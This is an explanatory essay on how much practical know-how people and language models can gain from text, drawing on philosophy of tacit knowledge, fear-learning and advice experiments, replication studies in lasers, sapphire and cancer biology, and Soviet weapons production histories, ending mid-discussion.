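# Learning Dangerous Know-How from Text: How Far Reading Substitutes for Practice in People and Language Models

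## What is know-how, and what does it mean to learn it from text?

Know-how is the ability to carry out a task successfully, whether or not the person who has it can describe how they do it. People have long passed some of it on in writing, with mixed results. Companies now build language models, AI systems that learn mostly from text, and some people have proposed keeping texts about weapons or hacking out of their training data. How much that would achieve depends partly on how much know-how a person or a model can gain by reading.

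Suppose a shopper reads on a label that a certain mushroom is poisonous. She can act on the warning without ever having seen anyone fall ill, because she only has to leave the mushroom alone. The label may even make her afraid of it. A soufflé recipe, however, leaves part of the procedure to the cook. Even if every line is true and a first-time cook remembers all of it, his soufflé can still collapse, because he has never seen egg whites at the right stiffness and does not know how gently to fold them in.

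Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, formulas or diagrams and pass on in that form, such as the oven temperature and number of eggs in a recipe. Tacit knowledge is what a practitioner uses but has not put into words, or cannot. A good cook uses both, and much of the argument about learning from text is about how much know-how is tacit and whether that part can be written down.

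### Knowing that and knowing how

The modern argument about know-how starts with Gilbert Ryle's address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle argued against "intellectualists", who hold that acting intelligently consists in considering true propositions and then acting on them. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. An intellectualist might answer that the stupid player did not really know the maxims, or did not think of the right one in time. But a poor player is unlikely to think of the right maxim when he needs it, and even if he does, he may not see that it applies, or how.

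In the same lecture, Ryle gives a more abstract argument, a regress. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first consulting some truth about how to do it. People can consult truths well or badly, since they can pick the wrong one. So they would first need to consult another truth about which truths to use, and another before that, and could never begin. Ryle concluded that knowing how to apply truths cannot be knowledge of some further truth.

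Ryle thought written instructions were useful to people who are still learning. He said recipes and rules belong to "manuals for novices". They describe how good cooks cook, but a cook's excellence lies in the cooking. "We can be instructed in truths, we can only be disciplined in methods," Ryle said. By discipline he meant exercises, with criticism and examples, through which a learner comes to notice and correct his own mistakes. He distinguished this from the drill that teaches a circus seal tricks. On this account, even plain facts take some know-how to use. A man may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but not use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village along the way.

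For decades, the received view was that knowing how is not a kind of knowing that, until Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in *Knowing How* that it is. Their case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* presents it, relies heavily on grammar. "Mary knows where her piano is" is true when Mary knows a proposition that answers the question of where her piano is. "Mary knows how to make pasta" has the same structure, so it should be true when she knows an answer to the question of how she could make pasta. Knowing one recipe is enough. In general, S knows how to Φ just in case, for some way *w* of Φ-ing, S knows that *w* is a way S could Φ.

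Some critics reply that other languages work differently. Russian has a separate verb for practical knowing, so a Russian speaker can say without contradiction that John knows how to play the piano (using the ordinary verb) but doesn't know how to play it (using the practical one). Intellectualists can answer that the first half means only that John knows how *one* plays the piano, which leaves open whether he knows how he himself could play it.

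The larger problem is that the formula looks too easy to satisfy. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that this is a way she could swim too. If the beginner believes it, she has a true answer to the question of how she could swim, but she may still drown if someone throws her into the pool. Intellectualists often respond that she knows the proposition under the wrong "mode of presentation". They say she grasps that way of swimming as an onlooker does, while knowing how requires grasping it practically. Critics find this obscure, and some suspect that a practical grasp is just know-how under another name.

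A more definite version comes from Carlotta Pavese, who models practical representation on computer programs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes her account, a person represents a task practically when she represents all its parts, and how they combine, through instructions she can already execute. This seems useful well beyond the original dispute, because it suggests when a text will teach a procedure, and why the same page can be enough for one reader and nearly useless to another. "Fold in the egg whites" is a single step for a trained cook. For the neighbour it is a task whose parts he has never performed, and the recipe's author would have to keep dividing it until the instructions reached movements he can already make, if they ever did.

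Intellectualists answer the regress argument by pointing out that people act on what they know without contemplating it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob without thinking that turning it opens the door. If using knowledge can be that automatic, the regress never starts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* responds in Ryle's defence that if a piece of knowledge comes into play appropriately but not intelligently, it is hard to see how it explains the intelligence of the action. The regress argument is still in dispute, and the chess player argument looks stronger.

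This debate matters less to learning from text than its length suggests, since both camps agree that the beginner by the pool cannot swim. Jason Stanley himself later wrote a paper on motor skill with the neuroscientist John Krakauer. In lecture notes on that paper, Protevi (2016) reports their view that skill requires both knowledge and "acuity", which is increased precision in the actions a person selects and need not involve knowing any proposition. It is hard to see how a book could supply this precision, though it might supply the knowledge.

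The remaining disagreement is partly about what "know-how" means. Stanley and Williamson hold that a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt he cannot do, while their opponents doubt that he knows how to do it *himself*. If know-how means the ability to carry out the task, the instructor has explicit knowledge of the stunt but lacks know-how.

### What practitioners leave unwritten

A second line of thought concerns why skilled people so often fail to write down what they do. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, had already observed that a cyclist can keep her balance with no idea how she does it, or with an entirely wrong one. He explained that a skilled person relies on many particulars while attending to something else. A batsman, for example, watches the ball, and he misses the stroke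 if he looks at the bat. Attending to the particulars spoils the performance, so skilled people are poorly placed to report them.

Polanyi argued that people can teach a skill without being able to tell all they know about it. In his view, instruction works only through the pupil's own intelligent effort to carry it out, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered for himself something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that this may help in training, but a learner who has mastered these acts separately must still find the knack of coordinating them.

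Polanyi thought the problem extended beyond physical skills. He called textbook knowledge of symptoms useless to a medical student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. He also cited Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. Polanyi used this case to show how delicate recognition is, but it also suggests that a richer record, such as film, may capture some knowledge that words and even photographs do not.

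In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins complains of Polanyi's tendency to mystify, and divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it goes unspoken.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins defines relational tacit knowledge as what we could describe if someone made the effort. It goes unsaid because someone is keeping a secret, or because an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. A cook who has used one oven for twenty years, for example, may not think to mention that its top shelf burns things. Better text can supply this kind of knowledge, at least a bit at a time. Until someone describes it, the learner cannot tell it from deeper kinds of tacit knowledge and has to get it by spending time with a person who has it. Collins began by studying scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s, and in hindsight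 he thinks much of their tacit knowledge was relational.

Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the trained body, such as the ability to balance on a bicycle or the way a cook turns the wrist to fold a batter. Collins holds that people could in principle make this knowledge explicit too. A complete written account of balancing might let an engineer build a machine that rides a bicycle, but a human reader would still have to practise, because nobody can follow such an account fast enough to stay upright. Collins attributes such limits to the bodies we happen to have, and gives the example of cycling on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly and a rider might have time to follow the instructions.

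Collective tacit knowledge lies in a community's practice. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He doubts that text can help here, because nobody can make such knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might.

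Language models are some evidence against this last verdict. The rules of a living language are a standard example of collective knowledge, because native speakers follow many rules that they could not state. Nobody has written all of these rules down, yet models learn to produce fluent prose from an enormous record of people following them. So a body of text can contain regularities that no single sentence in it expresses, and more text may help where better explanation would not. It is much less clear how far this extends to work in kitchens and laboratories, since people record little of what they do with their hands.

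Collins would not call what the model has knowledge, because he holds that machines do not share our social life, but this leaves open what the model can do. He also stresses that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. A soufflé recipe may fail a reader because its author forgot to mention which oven shelf to use, because the reader's wrist is untrained, and because the reader has never eaten a good soufflé.

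### How a language model meets text

A language model is a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set those numbers by training, and the first and largest stage is pretraining. They gather a vast collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces the quantity

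L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. After many recipes, a model will give a high probability to "peaks" following "whisk the egg whites until they form stiff". Nobody has to mark which sentences are facts and which are instructions, and the model learns from both in the same way. How facts come to sit in the parameters, and in what form, is a separate matter.

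Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Like pretraining, it changes the model's parameters. A model can also use information in its context without any change to its parameters. The context is the text the model has in front of it while answering, including documents that a user has supplied or that the model has looked up. The difference matters for any attempt to restrict what models learn from, because a user could still paste a soufflé recipe into the conversation even if a developer had removed every such recipe from the pretraining collection.

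Developers no longer train the leading models on text alone. Many models also learn from images, which can show what a caption leaves out, such as how stiff egg whites look. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well each attempt went. The task might be to solve a mathematics problem with a known answer or to write a program that passes a set of tests. This is closer to what Ryle meant by exercises with correction than to instruction in truths, although very few of the exercises involve physical work such as cooking.

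When a recent model does something well, we can't conclude that it learned to do so by reading. It may have practised during training, and outsiders often know too little about that training to tell.

### Three claims about a model that "knows how"

Someone who warns that a model knows how to do something dangerous may have any of these in mind:

- The model can state a procedure for doing it.
- The model can carry out the procedure.
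- A person whom the model instructs can carry out the procedure.

Knowing about a task, performing it and teaching it are different abilities, and evidence of one is not automatically evidence of the others. Ryle remarked that a man might know the general truths about cooking or driving well enough to be a good teacher and still perform stupidly himself. Similarly, a model could in principle teach people to do a task that it cannot do. Ryle also thought that giving good advice requires abilities to abstract, express and impress, which a capable performer may lack.

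A model can easily state the soufflé recipe, but it cannot bake one without a kitchen and some means of acting in it. Whether the neighbour succeeds with the model's help depends partly on which steps he can already perform. In work that consists of writing, such as programming, stating a procedure and carrying it out are much more similar.

Researchers need different tests for these claims. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an agreed way of scoring, used to compare models with one another or with people. A benchmark of written questions can show that a model states procedures correctly, but it is weak evidence about whether a reader could use the answers. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Researchers can measure it with a randomised controlled trial, an experiment in which chance decides which participants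 get the model. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the model. A low uplift figure is ambiguous, because the model's instructions may have been poor or the people without it may have found good ones online.

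## Can people learn dangers and skills from words alone?

People who can learn from others avoid much of the risk and effort of trial and error. If one forager eats a berry, falls ill and tells her companions, they can leave the berry alone without getting ill themselves. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) uses this idea to help explain how humans came to live in so many environments. He thinks people survive by reasoning about cause and effect, which lets them invent tools, traps and medicines within a lifetime. Language then lets them share the results, which takes much less effort and risk than everyone discovering them separately.

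Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, think this account credits individuals with too much understanding. In their view, tools and practices improve over many generations as people copy one another, and the people who use them often do not know why they work.

Preparing poisonous plants is a good test of the disagreement. In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker counts detoxifying plants among the achievements of reasoning. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes a case that looks more like copying. Bitter varieties of cassava, a starchy root, release cyanide, and Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon process the roots for several days before anyone eats them. A sceptical cook who tested which steps were necessary would probably conclude that boiling alone was enough, because it removes the bitter taste and prevents the immediate symptoms. Chronic cyanide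 poisoning can take years to appear, and by then she would have little reason to connect it with the steps she had dropped.

If Henrich is right, a procedure can be useful to people without their knowing why it works, which is encouraging for learning from text. But a reader who doesn't know why it works cannot tell which steps are safe to skip, or what to change when her roots or pots differ from the ones the instructions were written for.

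Boyd and colleagues also discuss what happens when intelligent people have nobody to copy. In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships to look for the North West Passage, with three years of food and an extensive library. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and everyone died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals, make skin clothing and manage dog sleds, and survived. The comparison is weak evidence about text, because Franklin's library presumably contained little about Netsilik hunting, and Amundsen could watch his teachers and practise in front of them as well as listen.

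In another of their cases, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older Polar Inuit of Greenland who knew how to make kayaks. The survivors remembered kayaks and would have benefited from them, but could not work out how to build one. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how.

### Warnings

Psychologists have studied fear more closely than any other kind of learning from words. In ordinary fear conditioning, a researcher repeatedly shows someone a harmless picture and follows it with a mild electric shock, until the picture alone makes the person sweat. Instructed fear conditioning replaces the pairings with a sentence:

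1. The researcher attaches electrodes and sets the shock to a level that the participant finds unpleasant but tolerable.
2. The participant sees two or more neutral pictures and hears or reads that shocks will follow one of them and never the other.
3. The pictures appear repeatedly. The researcher records skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and may ask how afraid the participant feels and how strongly she expects a shock.
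4. No shock ever follows the threatening picture, so a stronger reaction to it must come from what the participant was told.

Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps used this method in *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces* (2004). They showed participants a neutral face and warned them to expect one to three shocks with it. Participants then reacted more strongly to the face, about as strongly as a second group who had received shocks with it and a third who had watched someone else receive them. When Olsson and Phelps flashed the face too briefly for anyone to notice it consciously, the second and third groups still reacted, but the people who had only been warned did not. A verbal warning may therefore depend on the listener noticing and recognising the dangerous thing.

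In *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) tested whether real experience adds anything once someone has a clear warning. They showed 32 students three snowflake-like figures and told them that shocks would sometimes follow two of the figures and never the third. In a training phase, one of the two threatening figures came with real shocks. The other came with a drawing of a lightning bolt, which the researchers said stood in for a shock to spare the students too many real ones. They then told the students that all shocks would be real from then on, but gave none.

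In this final phase, the students expected shocks about equally after both threatening figures, and their skin responses to the two were similar. They initially reported more fear of the figure that had really come with shocks, but the difference was no longer significant by the second set of ratings. Raes and colleagues had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects but not small ones, so experience may have added slightly more than they found. The lightning bolt alone may also have made the second figure somewhat frightening.

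A useful warning should change what people do as well as how they feel. In *Safe From Harm*, Dymond, Schlund and colleagues (2012) gave 90 people shocks after one coloured circle and none after another. Participants then learned that pressing a key could cancel a coming shock. Some had to find the right key by trial and error. Others were also told about a new circle, which they had never seen with a shock, and which key to press when it appeared. In the final test they avoided the new circle about as reliably as the one they had learned about directly. The analysis left out anyone who had failed to press the key on any of the instructed trials, which makes instruction look somewhat more effective, but it still included 27 of the group's 30 members.

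A third group in this experiment had to infer the danger. Before any shocks, they learned to match coloured circles with nonsense words, and two of the colours shared a word. One of those two later became the signal for a shock. When the other appeared, participants pressed the key about 70% of the time, although nobody had told them it was dangerous and no shock had ever followed it. So people can treat something as dangerous just because it shares a label with a known danger.

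In all these experiments, people had good reason to believe the source of the instructions. Half of the students in the study by Raes and colleagues rated how credible its instructions were, and the average was 8.5 out of 10. People may respond much less to an anonymous warning online.

Most participants had also already felt the shock, so they only had to learn from words when to expect one. Schilhab (2015), in *Words as cultivators of others minds*, argues that language in general works this way, by reviving traces of the listener's own earlier experience. She cites evidence that reading "cinnamon" activates parts of the brain that process smells. If she is right, a warning recombines things the listener has already experienced. This seems plausible for shocks, though it is harder to say which earlier experiences help someone understand a danger like radiation.

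Experiments with children come closer to testing how people learn about an unfamiliar danger. In *The effects of verbal information and approach-avoidance training on children's fear-related responses*, Lester, Lisk and colleagues (2015) studied 160 children aged 7 to 11 who had no experience of quolls or quokkas, two Australian marsupials. Some children heard a threatening story about one animal and a pleasant story about the other. Others used a joystick to practise pushing pictures of one animal away and pulling pictures of the other closer. The stories had much larger effects on the children's fears and on how far they kept from the animals, and adding joystick practice to the stories made no detectable difference. Joystick practice is a poor substitute for a bad experience with a real animal, but Raes and colleagues describe an earlier study of six- to eight-year-olds in which threatening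 information about an unknown animal had about as much effect as a bad experience with it, and the two together had a larger effect.

People in these experiments only had to press a key or keep a hand out of a box, which they could already do easily. This is probably a large part of why the warnings worked so well. The results are therefore little evidence of how well warnings work when acting on them takes skill, such as a warning to a new driver not to brake too hard on ice.

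### Advice

Telling someone how to succeed is harder than warning them of a danger, because the listener has to carry out the advice. Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, using ten simple video games in which coloured blocks moved around a screen. Players were told only which keys the games used, so they had to discover for themselves which blocks were dangerous, which were useful and how to win.

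Eighty people formed ten chains of eight. Each person had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player. They started from the message they had received, which they could edit or delete, and they earned more if the next player did well. The first players, who had no messages, won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before. Later players also needed fewer key presses to finish a level.

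Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain got about as far as the average lone player, in roughly the same number of lives. So a newcomer with a message and two lives did about as well as someone who had made all the earlier attempts themselves. This suggests that a few sentences could preserve most of what was worth remembering. The median message had two sentences in the first generation and six in the eighth.

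The comparison is not exact. Lone players resumed from the last level they had reached, while each new member of a chain had to start over, which probably held the chains back. People with unlimited lives may also have taken more risks. The researchers also made it easier to pass on knowledge by letting players build on an inherited text. Someone who has to write from scratch may forget what a predecessor knew.

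Players wrote about ways to lose more often than ways to win, and they mostly added both kinds of information in the first generation of a chain. Later players added fewer concrete facts and somewhat more general strategy, such as not getting trapped in a corner. Players tended to do better when the message they received had concrete statements about how the game worked or what to do in it. Message length made no difference once the researchers accounted for content. Some people failed the first level of a game that their predecessor had completed, but they passed the text on largely intact, and performance often recovered with the next person.

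Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, used ten games of the same kind and randomly assigned 120 people to play with no advice, advice from an earlier human player, or advice from a computer model that had played the game. Human advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. The model's advice helped at least as much.

Warnings helped again in four games, where people and computer players who had received them died 37% to 67% less often. Positive advice helped too. In a game where players had to combine objects to make new ones, those whose message mentioned this found the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster, though they still had to do the combining themselves.

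The computer player makes it easier to see how advice and experience can work together. It keeps a collection of guesses about the rules of the game and updates them using Bayes' rule:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T).

Here T is a possible set of rules, E is what the player has experienced and L is the advice. P(T) is how plausible the rules are in advance, with simpler rules counting as more plausible. P(E | T) is how likely the player's experiences would be if those rules were true, which the program estimates by simulating the game. P(L | T) is how likely someone who believed those rules would be to write that advice, which the program gets from a language model. If the advice is to avoid yellow objects, rules that make them deadly become more probable before the player has touched one.

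The formula also helps explain why false warnings can persist. One person and one computer player received a message wrongly claiming that green blocks were dangerous. Both avoided green for the first three attempts, while other players touched it about five times on average. A player who believes such a warning never touches green and so never learns that it is safe. False advice to try something should be easier to correct, because the player acts on it and sees it fail. With only two players, the example shows that a false warning can persist this way, but not how often. About 11% of the human messages contained some error.

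Advice helped people much less in games that required fast reactions and precise control. In one of these, a shooting game called *aliens*, warnings reduced deaths but advice in general barely improved people's results. The researchers conclude that advice cannot replace motor practice. By contrast, a planning program that received the true rules of every game solved most of them within its first life. It could already control its block precisely, so it mainly lacked the rules.

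Colas and colleagues also tested a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, playing by itself with the same human advice. It reached the second level in only three of the ten games and did not do significantly better with advice than without. The successful computer player used the same language model to interpret messages, but combined it with explicit guesses about the rules and a separate planner. So the language model could apparently extract useful information from the advice, but needed the rule guesses and planner to play well. Meta released LLaMA-3.1-70B in 2024, and it is much weaker than current models, so this result does not establish a limit on language models in general.

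Experience can also be difficult for such systems to use. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and language agents play several strategy games repeatedly. In a small version of Othello, for example, beginners are tempted to flip as many discs as possible, which often leaves them with worse moves later. People gradually made fewer shortsighted choices like this. Agents designed to learn from their own earlier games improved less steadily, and their gains often disappeared. The experiment did not test whether beginners who were only told "don't grab discs early" would have improved as much as those who played.

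### Practice

People can learn to talk about an activity much better than they can do it. Schilhab recounts a thought experiment by Harry Collins, in which a child grows up weightless on a spaceship and returns to Earth at age eight. Even if Collins is right that she could learn to say everything that can be said about weight just from talking with the adults on board, she would still have to learn to walk.

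Paul Fitts and Michael Posner's *Human Performance* (1967) gives the standard description of how people get from instructions to fluent performance, in three stages. In the cognitive stage, the learner tries to understand what to do. A beginner at touch typing looks at a chart of the keyboard, remembers which finger goes where and perhaps talks herself through each word. She is slow and makes large mistakes. In the associative stage, she connects what she sees more directly with what she does, and her errors become smaller and rarer. In the autonomous stage, she types with little attention and can think about what she is writing. By then she may have to move her fingers to remember where a letter is.

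The stages describe how people learn a skill more than they explain it. In *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (1982), the psychologist John Anderson proposed a mechanism in which people first store instructions as facts, and use general procedures they already have to interpret those facts one at a time. This is flexible because the same procedures work for typing, geometry or cooking, but slow because the learner has to retrieve each fact and hold it in mind while acting on it.

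Practice then changes the form of the knowledge, in a process Anderson called compilation. This process merges steps that regularly occur together and builds the retrieved facts into the procedure, so the learner no longer has to recall them. "To type a letter, recall its position, then choose a finger, then move it there" becomes something like "to type T, strike up with the left index finger". Further practice strengthens the rules that work and narrows the situations in which they apply.

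On this account, a good manual can supply the facts for the first stage. Compilation happens gradually, and only when the learner carries out the procedure, so reading the chart a hundred times would not make anyone a fluent typist. The account also avoids Ryle's regress, in which a person would need to consult one truth about how to apply another, because the general procedures for following instructions need not come from instructions.

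Anderson developed the theory for mental skills, including geometry proofs, so the need for practice is not limited to physical skills. But a geometry student can practise with a book and a pencil, and can often check whether a proof works. A beginner at a manual skill needs the physical materials, and may not notice what went wrong. The beginner also has to acquire what Collins calls somatic tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that lies in the trained body.

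Text may teach manual skills badly for reasons beyond leaving out how the movements look, since watching the movements doesn't seem to teach the skills either. In *Easier Seen Than Done* (2018), Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien reported six experiments with more than 2,200 people, who watched videos of others performing skills such as throwing darts and moonwalking. Participants who watched many times rated their own ability higher than those who watched less, but they did no better when they tried the skill themselves.

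Kardas and O'Brien suggest that repeated watching teaches people which steps to take, but not what the steps feel like. In one experiment, people who watched a juggler and then briefly held the pins, without juggling them, became less confident about how much they had learned. The experiments tested watching without practice, so they don't show whether a video helps someone who goes on to practise. It may well help, if knowing the steps shortens the first stage of learning.

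People who have watched a skill tend to overestimate how much they learned, which makes it difficult to judge teaching materials by asking the people who used them. In a trial with novices at the laboratory bench, participants rated videos as more helpful than chatbots. The videos may really have been more helpful, since they show movements that a written answer leaves out, but the participants may also have overestimated what they learned from them. Their success at the task is much better evidence than their ratings.

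Words seem to work well for teaching people what to avoid, and they are useful for teaching what to try first. In both cases, the listener can usually already make the necessary movements and only needs to know when to make them. Words work poorly for teaching people to perform a physical skill fluently. Someone with excellent instructions may know what to practise and which mistakes to look for, and so need less practice, but she will still need a good deal of it.

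## Have people reproduced difficult or dangerous technology from documents alone?

Scientists copying a colleague's apparatus can already perform most of the steps, whereas a beginner reading about juggling has never made most of the movements described. Written instructions should therefore work much better for the scientists. Researchers have followed several such attempts in ordinary science, and historians have described others in weapons programmes.

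### The laser that nobody built from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, which ran on carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found seven British laboratories that had built the TEA laser or were trying to, and later interviewed scientists at five in North America. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including unpublished drafts and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Every laboratory that copied the laser had visited or telephoned one that already had it, or hired someone who had worked there.

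Some of the gaps in the literature were deliberate. Scientists who saw one another as competitors answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always included enough detail to prove it had built the device, but never enough for anyone else to build one.

Other gaps were unintentional, and Collins explains one of them in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them. People working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which left a long wire between it and the top electrode. A long wire has high inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and this stopped the laser from working. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen the capacitor held up next to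 the electrode on a metal frame.

Sometimes the experts could not have supplied the missing detail, because they did not know it either. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory worked out that another group's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said he spotted this only because of his previous experience. One of the scientists who developed the laser had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

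Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thinks collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

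This evidence against documents is weaker than it may seem. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first, and Collins mentions a much fuller one that appeared later, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it when he wrote, though its staff had begun by telephoning the authors to check the measurements. Laboratories that could telephone an expert had little reason to work without one, so we can't tell how far they would have got on their own. Collins does not rule out that someone could reinvent the device without any help from the literature. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more complicated version.

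Contact with experts did not guarantee success either. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy did not work. They could not explain why, and they gave up.

### Twenty years of sapphire

Physicists at Moscow State University claimed for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, took an extraordinarily long time to stop. They expressed this as a quality factor, or Q, which is high when a crystal loses little energy with each vibration. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value in a time

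τ = Q / (πf).

The highest Q that the Moscow group reported was 4 × 10⁸, which corresponds to a decay time of about 53 minutes for a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second. Western physicists wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but until 1999 they could not measure a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group at Glasgow finally measured a high Q in sapphire. Some of its members spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not get a high Q on either visit. The physicist returned in 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after another week of very long days they measured a Q above 10⁸.

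To make the measurement, physicists hang the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, set it vibrating and watch the vibration die away. Any energy that escapes into the thread or its clamp makes the Q look lower than it is. The Moscow group had published a book that covered much of this, including the need for a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. But the right amount of fat is hard to describe, and the Glasgow physicists learned to judge it by how the band of grease on the crystal looked. Their visitor sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. They adopted the ear method and found that some people's skin worked reliably while other people's was too dry.

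The same book included a diagram of a crystal hanging from a very short thread. The Moscow physicists really did use very short threads, because a long one is more likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy, but a reader could easily have thought the drawing was simplified. The Glasgow physicists had been using long threads. The visitor also used a poorer vacuum until the final measurements, which halved the time needed to pump out the air before each run and so allowed more runs.

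The leader of the Glasgow team said the main thing they learned was patience. They had been inclined to accept a Q when several runs gave the same value, but their visitor would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result. Papers rarely mention how many attempts a result took. Collins recommends that they do, because readers who don't know how difficult a procedure is may give up too early. They are even more likely to give up if they doubt that the result is real, as some Western physicists did. The Glasgow group came to trust the Russian result within days of arriving in Moscow, long before they could repeat it.

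It is hard to tell how much each of these changes mattered, because the physicists made several at once and also changed the crystal. Visits were not strictly necessary, since Collins notes that an Australian group using tungsten wire briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999.

### Cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology provides better evidence of how often written methods fall short than the two cases of lasers and sapphire. The project set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened.

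| Stage | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Selected for repetition | 193 |
| Paper alone was enough to design a full protocol | 0 |
| Protocol passed peer review | 87 |
| Laboratory work began | 76 |
| Completed | 50 |

The zero partly reflects the project's aim of repeating each experiment faithfully, which meant asking about details that a competent biologist might have guessed well enough. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications. For one of these, the missing details were catalogue numbers, how densely to grow the cells and some instrument settings. Ten experiments needed what Errington and colleagues called extreme clarifications. In one case, they could not tell from the paper how many cells to inject into each mouse or on which days to take measurements.

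The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For another 32%, they were not at all helpful or did not reply. When asked for details, one laboratory answered that "a standard procedure was used". The procedure was presumably standard in that laboratory, and someone there could have written it down, so this looks like relational tacit knowledge.

Even a much better document was often not enough. By the time laboratory work began, the teams had a complete protocol reviewed by outside experts, and often the original materials too. They still had to change the procedure in 51 of the 76 experiments they started, and they managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51.

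In one experiment, the teams could not start treating mice until their tumours gave off a detectable glow. No glow appeared on the published schedule, so the teams selected brighter cells, ran a small pilot study to find a schedule that worked, and completed the experiment. Another experiment required at least 80% of a batch of cells to take up a particular gene. The teams tried new cells, new genetic material and changes that the original authors suggested, but never reached 80%, and they stopped when the costs got too high.

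The number of experiments fell from 193 to 50 partly because the project dropped some to save money or could not get materials, so the fall does not measure missing knowledge. For one set of experiments, a legal agreement to share a piece of DNA was still unsigned after more than a year, so the team made its own. Some procedures may have failed because the original finding was wrong. The figure of 50 counts the experiments the teams could carry out, whether or not the results matched the original ones. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports that comparison separately.

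Longer and more careful papers would have helped with some of these problems. An author can easily state where to put the capacitor or how many cells to inject. The right amount of grease is harder to describe, and nobody could have warned readers about the transformer before someone noticed that it mattered. The mice's original schedule may have been right for the original laboratory, but no author can know every way in which a reader's cells, animals and equipment will differ.

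### Weapons programmes that had the plans

Weapons programmes usually have more money than university laboratories, and some have the backing of a dictator. But their secrecy cuts them off from people who could help.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks that people who assess the risk of these weapons pay too much attention to written information. She bases much of her argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* on the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons. A Russian institute designed them, and the Soviet authorities sent extensive protocols and samples to the factories that were to produce them. Factory staff could not produce either weapon until some of its original designers came to work with them.

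Producing the anthrax weapon at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, took five years. Scientists from the Russian site filled the gaps in the local staff's knowledge by working alongside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, expertise and environment then took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

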